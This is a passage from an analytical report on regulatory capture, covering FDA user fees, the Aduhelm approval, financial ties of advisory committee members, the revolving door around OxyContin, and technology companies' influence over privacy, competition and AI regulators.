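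The same reasoning could also explain the deadline effect. Reviewers may take all the time they have when a drug worries them, so riskier drugs would reach the deadline more often even if nobody rushed. Alternatively, the deadline may cut short a discussion that would have uncovered the problem. Ron Kavanagh, an FDA reviewer from 1998 to 2008, told POGO that applications could run to 160,000 pages and that there were "a lot of things I simply didn't look at". His account supports the second explanation, but he is one former employee, and the agency fired him.

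An FDA reviewer with unresolved doubts can meet the deadline by either approving or refusing the drug, since the deadline only requires a decision. If deadlines cause bad approvals, something else must make refusal harder than approval, such as pressure from patients, managers or the company.

### Lives saved by speed

Median review times fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months after the 2012 renewal. If a hypothetical drug prevented 600 deaths a year, approving it 16.7 months earlier would prevent about 835 more deaths. A slower review would have to prevent at least that much harm to justify the delay.

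Hiring more reviewers can speed up decisions without making reviews less careful, because it can cut the time applications wait to be read. According to POGO, the share of new drugs that the FDA approved on the first attempt rose from 36 percent of those submitted in fiscal year 1993 to 95 percent of those submitted and decided in 2015. Lower standards could explain the rise, but so could better applications, because companies now meet the FDA more often before they apply.

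In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee laws was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs submitted under the first two fee laws and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life. They considered this an extreme upper limit because it attributed all of the harm from those drugs to the fee laws.

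Philipson and colleagues calculated these figures from the economic value of earlier sales, not from counts of patients who lived longer. They estimated that value at $14 billion to $31 billion and converted it into years of life at $100,000 a year. Companies received $7 billion to $11 billion of it. Consumers gained the remaining $7 billion to $20 billion, or 70,000 to 200,000 years of life at the same rate. Even the low end of that range exceeds 56,000.

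The estimate could still be too favourable to the fee laws. It is based on what people pay for a drug, but patients and insurers also pay for drugs that turn out not to work. It leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings. It covers the early years of the fees, when the FDA was clearing a long queue, so it provides little evidence about whether cutting a review from 10 months to 8 would help today.

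### Other pressure for speed

AIDS activists, as well as companies, pressed the FDA for faster approval, and the activists were doing so before any company paid a fee. In 1992 the agency also set up accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a laboratory measurement, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company is then supposed to confirm the benefit with another trial.

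The FDA's approval of eteplirsen in 2016 shows how hard it is to separate these pressures. The drug treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that mainly affects boys and had no approved treatment. The company's main study had usable data from only 11 patients. Families told an FDA advisory committee that the drug had helped, but the data showed the boys getting worse. A senior FDA scientist called the drug "a scientifically elegant placebo". The agency approved it, although its commissioner, Robert Califf, accepted that the company had not yet established a benefit.

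Both the company and the patients wanted this decision, and there is no sign that the fee influenced it. Researchers would learn more from a regulator that adopted fees while patients and legislators stayed quiet, but no one has found such a case. Fees, patient campaigns and new laws all grew at the same time.

### The approval of Aduhelm

Critics of the FDA most often cite Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen tested it in two trials of the same design, each with more than 1,600 people with early-stage disease. In March 2019 the company stopped both because an interim analysis predicted they would fail.

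That October, after analysing more data, Biogen announced that one trial had succeeded after all. Patients on the high dose had declined 22 percent less over 18 months than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The high dose had no benefit in the other trial. Brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in about 40 percent of patients on the high dose, though many had no symptoms.

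In November 2020 the FDA asked an advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. On June 7, 2021, the FDA approved the drug anyway, using accelerated approval on the grounds that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. Officials had told the committee in November that they were not using amyloid in this way. Three committee members resigned in protest, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School.

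*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, a December 2022 report by two committees of the House of Representatives, documents at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019. The committees found that the agency had not properly recorded all of its contacts with the company. FDA and Biogen staff had also written a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The agency had considered Aduhelm for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after about three weeks of review. It first approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people at an early stage. The FDA said it had based its decision on the science and that it often needs to talk to companies.

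Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in 2022 to cover the drug only for patients in approved studies, and few people ever took it. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024. The Petrie-Flom Center attributes the withdrawal to poor sales and doubts about effectiveness, while Biogen said it was moving money to other Alzheimer's drugs and had no new concerns about safety or effectiveness.

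### Whether Aduhelm is a case of capture

To meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, a critic must define the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry deliberately caused the shift.

The FDA approved Aduhelm without good evidence that it helped patients, which a critic could say the public interest requires. But accelerated approval deliberately accepts weaker evidence for serious diseases, and one could reasonably defend doing so for Alzheimer's. The FDA's reliance on amyloid also looks better in hindsight. In 2022, a large trial found that lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27 percent. This does not show that Aduhelm worked, but it makes it more plausible that the FDA made an honest mistake or took a defensible risk.

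The case for a shift in policy is fairly strong. The FDA made three decisions that favoured Biogen: it overrode a nearly unanimous committee, changed the basis for approval late in the review, and initially let the company sell the drug to groups of patients the company had not studied.

It is less certain that Biogen caused the shift. The House committees documented that the company worked unusually closely with the officials who made the decision, but did not show that the FDA would have refused the drug otherwise. Alzheimer's patients and the charity that represents them also campaigned for the drug, and some senior officials seem to have sincerely believed in it. Capture also means a repeated or consistent pattern, and this was a single decision. The eteplirsen approval might be part of such a pattern, but it fits a pattern of yielding to desperate patients just as well.

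The evidence that fees influenced the decision is weaker still. Biogen's application fee was about $3 million, in a year when the FDA planned to collect roughly $1 billion under the fee law, and the agency would have kept the fee even after a refusal. The FDA approved the drug on the last day of a review period it had already extended by three months, but a refusal that day would also have met the deadline. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gets an even larger share of its budget from companies, yet it recommended refusing the same drug in December 2021. This suggests that heavy reliance on fees need not lead a regulator to approve a drug like Aduhelm. The comparison does not show whether negotiating targets with industry every five years affects decisions, because the FDA does this and the EMA does not.

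### Whether public money would make the FDA more independent

Former FDA commissioners at a 2007 panel agreed unanimously that money from Congress would be better than company fees. The main objection is that the agency would then depend on politicians for its whole budget. The National Academies' report noted the fear that, without fees, the budget would rise and fall with the political climate and the old delays would return.

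Events in 2025 and 2026 showed that politicians can put heavy pressure on the FDA and that company fees do little to protect it. The Trump administration laid off nearly 3,500 FDA employees in July 2025, although companies were still paying for a large part of the agency's work. Later that year the government shut down for six weeks because Congress had not passed a budget. The FDA stops collecting user fees during a shutdown, so it could not accept new applications that required a fee. *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters* (Brossi, Werner and Klock, 2026) reports that the draft commitment letter for the next fee law refers to "high attrition" among FDA staff.

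Political priorities have also affected which drugs get a fast review. In 2025 the FDA began offering vouchers that promised a decision within one to two months on drugs that served "national priorities". That November it awarded vouchers to Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk for obesity drugs on the day the White House announced that the companies had agreed to cut prices. Cheaper drugs may well benefit the public, but a price cut is not evidence that a drug is safe. *FDA turmoil* (2026), a commentary in Newsday, accuses the administration of tying certain approvals to political considerations.

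The White House has also had trouble filling the FDA's top job. In August 2026 President Trump chose one of his advisers, Heidi Overton, to lead the agency, which had faced high turnover and political pressure (Roll Call, *Trump picks White House adviser Overton to head FDA*, 2026). He withdrew the nomination in November after support among Republican senators wavered (Scripps News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). Analysts told Gardner (2026), in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*, that the withdrawal should not disrupt the agency's work.

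Fees can give politicians another way to influence the agency. The proposed deal for 2028 to 2032 would halve the application fee for companies that include data from an early trial based in the United States. It would also limit fee waivers for small businesses to American companies. FDA officials presented the deal as serving the administration's "America First" priorities, according to RAPS's *Graham*.

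The president could dismiss FDA staff and choose the commissioner whether company fees or Congress funded drug reviews. If Congress replaced the fees with public money, it would also control the more than 70 percent of the human-drug budget that companies now provide, and could threaten to cut it every year. Legislators might use that power to demand more careful reviews or to help a company in their district. Drug companies would no longer negotiate fees, but they could still lobby the politicians who set the budget. Marty Makary, a former FDA commissioner under Trump, says companies already use this route, and in November 2026 he publicly accused the White House of caving to industry lobbyists, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026).

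## Whether personal ties and later jobs change what drug overseers decide

Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, not to its staff. But an outside adviser may earn consulting fees from the company whose drug is under discussion, and an FDA reviewer may hope to work for that company later. Researchers know more about the advisers, who vote in public, than about the reviewers, because the FDA long kept its work on rejected drugs secret.

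### Advisers' ties and their votes

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of FDA drug advisory committees between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter grouped members by whether they had reported a financial interest in the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review), its competitors, both or neither.

Members tied only to the sponsor voted in its favour more often than members with no ties. Their odds of voting for the sponsor (the chance of a favourable vote divided by the chance of an unfavourable one) were 1.49 times as high. If 60 percent of members without ties voted for the sponsor (an invented figure), 69 percent of members tied only to the sponsor would. Members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had odds almost five times those of members with no ties, so in the same example 88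 percent of them would vote for the sponsor. But members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like those with none.

Two earlier studies found no statistically significant link between ties and votes, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). Pham-Kanter analyzed far more votes, which makes a modest effect easier to detect.

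Her comparison can't show that money changed anyone's vote, since companies may hire doctors who already think well of their drugs. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, addressed this in a later study of 21 years of meetings, summarised in the American Economic Association's *Expertise, Regulatory Incentives, and Oversight in Health Care* (2026). She used the timing of drug reviews to compare the same person's votes with and without a tie to the sponsor. Such a tie made a favourable vote 15 percentage points more likely, while ties to competitors made no difference. Most of the bias appeared in votes on questions other than approval, such as the safety of drugs already on sale.

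A few biased members will rarely decide the result. At the median meeting in the 2014 study, about 13 percent of members had a reported conflict, or two people on a committee of 15. If each were 15 percentage points more likely to vote yes, together they would add an average of 0.3 yes votes, which matters only when the rest of the committee is almost evenly split. But Kanter found that committees were more likely to side with a sponsor when a larger share of their members had ties to it.

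Not all studies find that conflicts of interest bias committee members' votes. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval.

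### Which ties a rule should forbid

If Kanter is right, banning every adviser with an industry tie excludes many people whose votes show no bias. A rule based on the number of ties would be worse, because it would restrict advisers who work for several companies more than those who work only for the sponsor. Kanter suggests limiting advisers with ties to the sponsor and keeping those with ties to its competitors, who can offer similar expertise.

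Strict conflict-of-interest rules can also exclude some of a committee's most expert members. In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could give to advisers with conflicts, then lifted the cap in 2012. Cooper and Golec found that excluding advisers with conflicts sharply reduced the average member's expertise and, unexpectedly, led to more votes for approval. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, also found that advisers with industry ties were generally more skilled, with more publications and more government research grants. These advisers voted for drugs more often, but Kyle and Camara estimated that removing their ties would have only a small effect on their votes.

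Advisers with several ties seem unbiased, and the reason matters for policy. They may depend less on any one company, in which case taking on more clients would make an adviser more independent. Or they may be more expert and sceptical to begin with, in which case a biased adviser who took on more clients would only look more independent. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that some advisers might add clients deliberately to hide a bias. She recommended looking at the kind of tie, and treating company shares and seats on company advisory boards as the most worrying.

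The FDA decides case by case whether advisers with financial conflicts may take part in meetings. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined 17 meetings of the two committees that review opioids, held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA issued 496 invitations to members, who sat out 15 times because of a conflict or the appearance of one. The agency granted one financial waiver, to a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, a kind of tie that made no difference in Kanter's data. The FDA withdrew its public guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, so outsiders cannot easily check whether its decisions are consistent.

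Members of the public who speak at committee meetings face looser rules, since the FDA only encourages them to disclose who paid them. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, the odds of favourable testimony were three to six times as high for speakers with financial conflicts as for other speakers. Some had accepted travel or lodging from the drug's maker. Even if they all told the truth, a company that pays for patients' travel can choose the patients who did well on its drug. Patients and consumers also have representatives on the committees. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has given less attention to these representatives than to its scientific advisers, although some of the representatives belong to groups that drug companies fund.

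### How much the FDA relies on its advisers

A biased vote does harm only if the FDA acts on it. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the agency's actions matched 262 (88 percent) of 298 committee votes between 2010 and 2021. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 97 percent of the new drugs that committees supported and a third of those they opposed. Many of the opposed drugs won approval years later, when new evidence may have emerged. Aduhelm was unusual because the FDA approved it only seven months after its committee opposed it.

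The high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the committees have much influence, because they may be predicting what the FDA was going to do anyway. The agency also writes the questions and chooses many of the people who answer them. Half of those who voted between 2017 and 2021 were temporary members, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. The FDA can appoint such members for a single meeting.

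The FDA has also consulted its advisory committees less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 committee meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. They cite an earlier finding that the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021.

In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its advisory committees wherever the law allowed, to reduce the appearance of industry influence. On the opioid committees, at least, these representatives had no vote. The FDA also convenes separate "expert panels", which officials told GAO are not subject to the law on federal advisory committees. If the agency uses these panels instead of committees, it could take outside advice without the usual safeguards, including checks for conflicts of interest.

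### Payments after the vote

Conflict rules cover an adviser's past and present income, but a company can also pay an adviser later. The journal Science (2018) looked at 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs that it approved between 2008 and 2014. According to federal payment records for 2013 to 2016, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors, and seven of those 40 received more than $1 million.

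In 2010, the cardiologist Jonathan Halperin sat on the committee that voted 7–1 for Brilinta, an AstraZeneca drug that prevents blood clots. AstraZeneca and its competitors later paid him more than $200,000 for travel, consulting and similar work. Halperin said the prospect of such payments had not influenced him, but agreed that expecting a reward could lead people to act against the public interest.

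The figures don't show that companies reward favourable votes. They include research funds that went to universities and money from competitors, some of which would presumably have preferred a refusal. Companies also want to hire the same leading specialists that the FDA wants as advisers. A better test would compare later payments to advisers who voted for and against the same drug, but when a vote is as lopsided as the one on Brilinta, there are few opponents to compare.

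Science also found ties that existed before or during the advisers' service. Of the 17 doctors who later received the most money, 11 had acknowledged support from competing companies in journal articles published around the time they advised the FDA. Five of the 11 had also acknowledged support from the maker of a drug they reviewed. The FDA had not publicly noted any of these ties. If Pham-Kanter's data omitted similar ties, some of the advisers she counted as independent were not, and sponsor ties may have influenced votes more than she measured.

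### Reviewers who join the industry

Outside advisers can work for companies while they serve, but FDA reviewers generally have to leave first. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 reviewers who had worked on approvals of cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. By early 2016, 27 were still at the agency and 15 had left and then worked or consulted for drug companies, according to Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*. Bien and Prasad could not find out where another eight worked, so the share who went to industry was between 27 and 42 percent. Science also found many former FDA staff working for or advising companies whose drugs they had overseen, as Gizmodo reported.

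Senior officials also leave the FDA for drug companies. Brennan (2018), in *Revolving Door Between Industry and FDA Continues to Spin*, noted that Wellington Sun, who had run the FDA division that reviews vaccines, joined the vaccine maker Moderna. Patrizia Cavazzoni became Pfizer's chief medical officer in 2025, shortly after she stopped running the FDA's drug centre. Later that year Eli Lilly hired Peter Marks, the agency's former top vaccine official. The Trump administration had forced Marks out of the FDA, so it is hard to argue that he had long been trying to please industry to get such a job.

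A former official can also be useful to a company without having favoured it while in government. Nestle (2024) discusses a *BMJ* report, based on emails released under freedom of information law, that the FDA told departing staff they could still influence the agency "behind the scenes".

### The OxyContin label

Critics of the revolving door often cite OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma began selling in 1996. The tablets release the drug slowly, and the original label said this delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Marketplace's *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis* (2017) recounts how Purdue relied on that sentence to market OxyContin to doctors. In 2007 the company admitted training its salespeople to present OxyContin as less addictive than competing opioids, according to Advisory Board (2018).

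Curtis Wright, the FDA's medical reviewer for OxyContin, later took a job at Purdue. ProMarket notes that by 2003 he was an executive there and testified that he still believed addiction to the drug was rare.

The company had given the FDA no studies showing that slow-release tablets were less prone to abuse. The sentence rested on a general theory that people are less likely to misuse a drug that takes effect slowly. In testimony quoted by Purdue Pharma (2017), Reder said he believed someone at the FDA had added the sentence on their own initiative. Purdue says Wright remembered it the same way. Both men worked for Purdue at some point, so neither is disinterested. If they are right, the FDA gave the company a valuable sales claim without evidence, but an official could have done that out of sincere belief in the theory.

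Patrick Radden Keefe's book *Empire of Pain* (2021) reports that federal prosecutors later alleged that Purdue employees had helped Wright write parts of the review. Such unusually close contact would be better evidence of influence than his later job, though it wouldn't show that anyone had offered him a job at the time.

The label's wording was also only part of the problem. Posner's *JUST UNSEALED* (2020) describes a 2006 Justice Department memo which concluded that senior Purdue executives had known about abuse of OxyContin within months of its launch, not five years later as they claimed. The memo recommended charging the executives with felonies, but the department's leaders refused. A company willing to hide what it knew about abuse might have oversold the drug even with a stricter label.

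### Reward for leniency or demand for expertise

Companies might hire former FDA officials to reward them for being lenient, or for their knowledge of how the agency works. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, gave the second explanation in KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. He said former staff help companies complete the right research and understand the routes to approval. He also doubted that one reviewer could do a company an improper favour without colleagues noticing.

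Companies' reasons for hiring former officials affect how officials behave before they leave. A reviewer who expects a reward for leniency has a reason to approve doubtful drugs, while one who expects companies to pay for skill may gain from a reputation for being thorough.

To tell whether companies hire former reviewers as a reward for favorable decisions or for their expertise, researchers would need to compare the decisions reviewers made before they left. Suppose that reviewers who stayed at the FDA approved 70 percent of similar applications (all figures here are invented). If those who later joined a company had approved 85 percent of that company's drugs and 70 percent of everyone else's, the job would more likely be a reward. If they had approved 65 percent of both, companies would seem to be hiring for expertise. Bien and Prasad could not make this comparison because the FDA kept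 its documents on refused drugs secret, so they could identify only reviewers who had worked on approvals. No published study appears to have made it for drug reviewers.

Studies of other US agencies have reached different conclusions. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues, however, found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcing the rules. Drug review is more like patent examination, because both involve approving or refusing applications, whereas an enforcement lawyer can impress future employers by winning cases. But several people share responsibility for a drug decision, which makes it harder for one of them to do a company a favour.

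Until someone studies drug reviewers directly, a later job in industry is poor evidence against any one official. *The Political Sociology of NICE*, a study of the British body that judges whether medicines are worth their cost, similarly treats frequent moves to industry as a sign that an agency as a whole is more likely to be captured, but not as proof that a particular person acted improperly.

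### The dismissal of the vaccine advisers

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Kennedy said the committee had persistent conflicts of interest, and he named the first replacements within days.

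Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that August that the share of committee members declaring a conflict of interest had fallen from about 43 percent in 2000 to about 5 percent in 2024. Some members may have failed to declare their ties, as some FDA advisers seem to have done, but that could explain the fall only if members had also become much less honest over those years.

Five percent of a 17-member committee is about one person, who could have sat out the relevant votes, as FDA advisers do. Even if every member had a conflict of interest, the committee would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture without evidence that manufacturers had skewed its recommendations.

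Dismissing every member let Kennedy choose a whole new committee. The new members owed their seats to a politician with strong views on vaccines, however independent they were of vaccine makers. In 2026 the committee received a new charter, which critics said could allow Kennedy to restrict access to vaccines further, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*.

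Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that by September 2026 the CDC had largely stopped issuing new vaccine recommendations, even though the FDA was still approving vaccines. The delay may well reduce manufacturers' sales, but it also leaves doctors and patients without official advice on new products. Vaccine policy questions remained unresolved in November, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

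## How technology companies have influenced their regulators

Researchers can study drug regulators through committee votes, approval dates and warning labels. Technology regulators decide fewer cases, which are harder to compare, and the United States has no equivalent of the FDA for AI. Research on technology companies has therefore concentrated on how they try to influence policy. Researchers have to look at individual decisions to learn whether the companies succeeded.

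### What policy experts have seen

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and other experts on AI policy. None of the experts worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

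| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | An example that came up |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Warning that rules would cost the US an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories and research centres |
| Managing information | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
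| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to famous chief executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm promising money to candidates who oppose regulation |

Only one expert mentioned companies flooding officials with information. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against their competitors, and one of them thought this made little sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars, since that cost alone keeps most rivals out.

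Experts disagreed about whether the revolving door between government and technology companies mattered yet. One recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had joined Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. The extra seat gave Microsoft more chance to be heard, but it isn't evidence that any policy changed.

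The counts show which channels experts noticed but don't measure how well each one works. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and the list may have prompted some answers. The interviews are nearly three years old, and donations would probably get more than four mentions today because AI companies and their investors have since begun to spend heavily on elections.

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, which makes claims of capture hard to test. Someone who wants rules mainly to prevent harm and someone who wants them mainly to encourage innovation could disagree about whether the same weak law served the public.

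### Counting attempts in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for industry influence in 100 news articles. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do. Two members of the team read each article and marked the mechanisms it described, and the team found 249 instances in total. The most common kinds involved shaping public debate, or breaking and reinterpreting laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 percent of the articles, and complaints about red tape in 15 percent.

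The results depend heavily on which articles the team read. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers had built while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the second. The Reuters articles were not a neutral sample either, because the team kept only those with headlines containing terms such as "antitrust", "regulat" or the name of a large technology company, which selects many articles about companies in trouble with the law.

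The mechanisms were also hard to identify consistently. Before comparing notes, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and none of the same ones in 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. Discussing the labels this way removes careless mistakes, but a team with a different view of the industry might have reached a different consensus.

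Many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. If a company breaks a privacy law and the regulator fines it, the company's conduct is counted even though the regulator did its job. An official who says that strict rules would make Europe less competitive may be repeating an industry's argument, or may have reached the same view independently. Birhane and colleagues accept that their data cannot link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome, and they repeated in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that they could not draw a causal conclusion. The list is most useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for.

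### Who gives regulators evidence

US agencies generally have to invite written comments before they issue a rule, and critics fear that companies use these comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of that idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, mass mailings and duplicates. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a test sample, the model found between 80 and 90 percent of the sources that human readers had marked.

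Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nearly seven from a trade association and nine or ten from a university or civil society group. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

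This is good evidence that companies do not overwhelm agencies with studies, but weaker evidence that they lack an advantage in information. A company's most valuable knowledge is often about its own product, and an engineer can describe how a model behaves without citing anyone. Companies can also tell officials things in private meetings that never appear in a public comment.

The study also doesn't show whether anyone at the agencies was persuaded. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Earlier research had found that comments from businesses influenced final rules more than comments from others. If both findings hold for AI, businesses may get the rules they want for reasons that have little to do with citations.

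Carvão, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, examined comments on the federal government's AI Action Plan and found that businesses broadly wanted light regulation but were "far from monolithic".

### Paying for research and evaluations

Technology companies also fund many of the experts whom regulators consult. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared this funding with the tobacco industry's in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They found that more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies. According to the summary in *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (2022), they argue that companies support work on AI ethics to look socially responsible while avoiding legislation.

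Mohamed Abdalla and others found in a 2023 study that the technology industry's presence in research on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots, rose by 180 percent between 2017 and 2022. Academics who study large models often need a company's computing power as well as its money.

This evidence doesn't show that funding changes what researchers conclude. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study suggested that companies don't need to change anyone's mind, because they can give money and prestige to academics who already agree with them. It is similarly hard to tell whether drug companies' payments change FDA advisers' views or go to advisers who already agree with the companies. Funding also doesn't guarantee favorable research. Birhane and colleagues presented their criticism of the industry at a conference that large technology companies have sponsored.

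Organisations that test AI models depend on developers for access. METR, which now evaluates models inside OpenAI, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to examine unreleased models. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings might lose that access. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the industry probably also has some indirect influence on AI auditors, because auditors and industry representatives attend or speak at some of the same events on AI policy and standards.

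### Ireland's Data Protection Commission

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018. Under it, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all chose Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most of the important investigations of large technology companies. Ireland also relies on such companies for jobs and tax revenue, which gives its government good reason to keep them happy even if they never ask for anything.

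For years critics complained that the commission was slow. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98 percent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved, though the commission disputed that figure.

Critics also thought the commission was too lenient. This criticism can be checked unusually well because the commission must show its draft decisions to the other national regulators. If they object and can't reach agreement with the commission, a board of all the EU's privacy regulators decides. The difference between the Irish draft and the final decision shows how far Ireland's judgement differed from that of its peers.

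| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021: what it told users about their data | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram, January 2023: use of data for advertising | At most about €59 million | €390 million |
| Facebook, May 2023: sending data to the United States | None | €1.2 billion |

All three cases involved Meta, and in each the other regulators insisted on a tougher result. In the last case, though, the Irish commission was tougher than the table suggests. Its draft ordered Facebook to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, and it thought adding a fine would be disproportionate. The order could have disrupted the whole service, so a captured regulator would have been unlikely to propose it.

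Later decisions suggest that the gap has narrowed. The commission fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and no other regulator objected to either draft decision. The commission may have become stricter on its own, or it may have learned what its peers would accept. Either way, the other regulators could still have objected if a company had won over the Irish one.

In September 2025 the Irish government named Niamh Sweeney as one of three commissioners at the Irish Data Protection Commission. She had lobbied for Facebook in Ireland and then for WhatsApp in Europe before leaving Meta in 2021. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission about her selection. Her past job is a reason to watch the Irish commission's decisions about Meta, but she shares power with two colleagues, and she may know better than most regulators where Meta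 would hide a problem. If her appointment makes the Irish commission more lenient toward Meta, other regulators will probably start objecting to its draft decisions on Meta more often than to those on TikTok or Google.

### Britain replaces the chair of its competition authority

Companies can also bypass a regulator by appealing to the ministers who appoint its leaders. In January 2025 the British government removed Marcus Bokkerink as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which reviews mergers and polices monopolies. It named Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair. Ministers wanted regulators to do more for economic growth and thought the authority was not doing enough.

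The timing looked bad because the authority had gained new powers over the largest digital companies three weeks earlier and was already investigating the cloud computing market, in which Amazon is one of the two leading firms. Technology companies had also complained about the authority before. Microsoft objected angrily in 2023 when the authority blocked its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, although the authority approved a revised deal later that year.

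The authority's next actions fit the charge of capture less well. A week after Gurr's appointment, the independent panel running the cloud inquiry provisionally recommended that the authority consider using its new powers against Amazon and Microsoft, and it kept that recommendation in its final report in July. In October 2025 the authority formally designated Google and Apple as companies on which it could impose special rules. Designation alone does not require a company to change anything, so the rules that follow will be a better test of whether the authority has been captured.

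There is no public evidence that Amazon or any other technology company asked for Bokkerink's removal. Ministers said openly that they wanted a regulator friendlier to business, and they may have believed that this would make voters richer. The episode shows that a regulator's legal powers do little to protect its chair. The next chair will know what happened to Bokkerink and may be more cautious, even if no company contacts them.

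### Delaying the EU's AI Act

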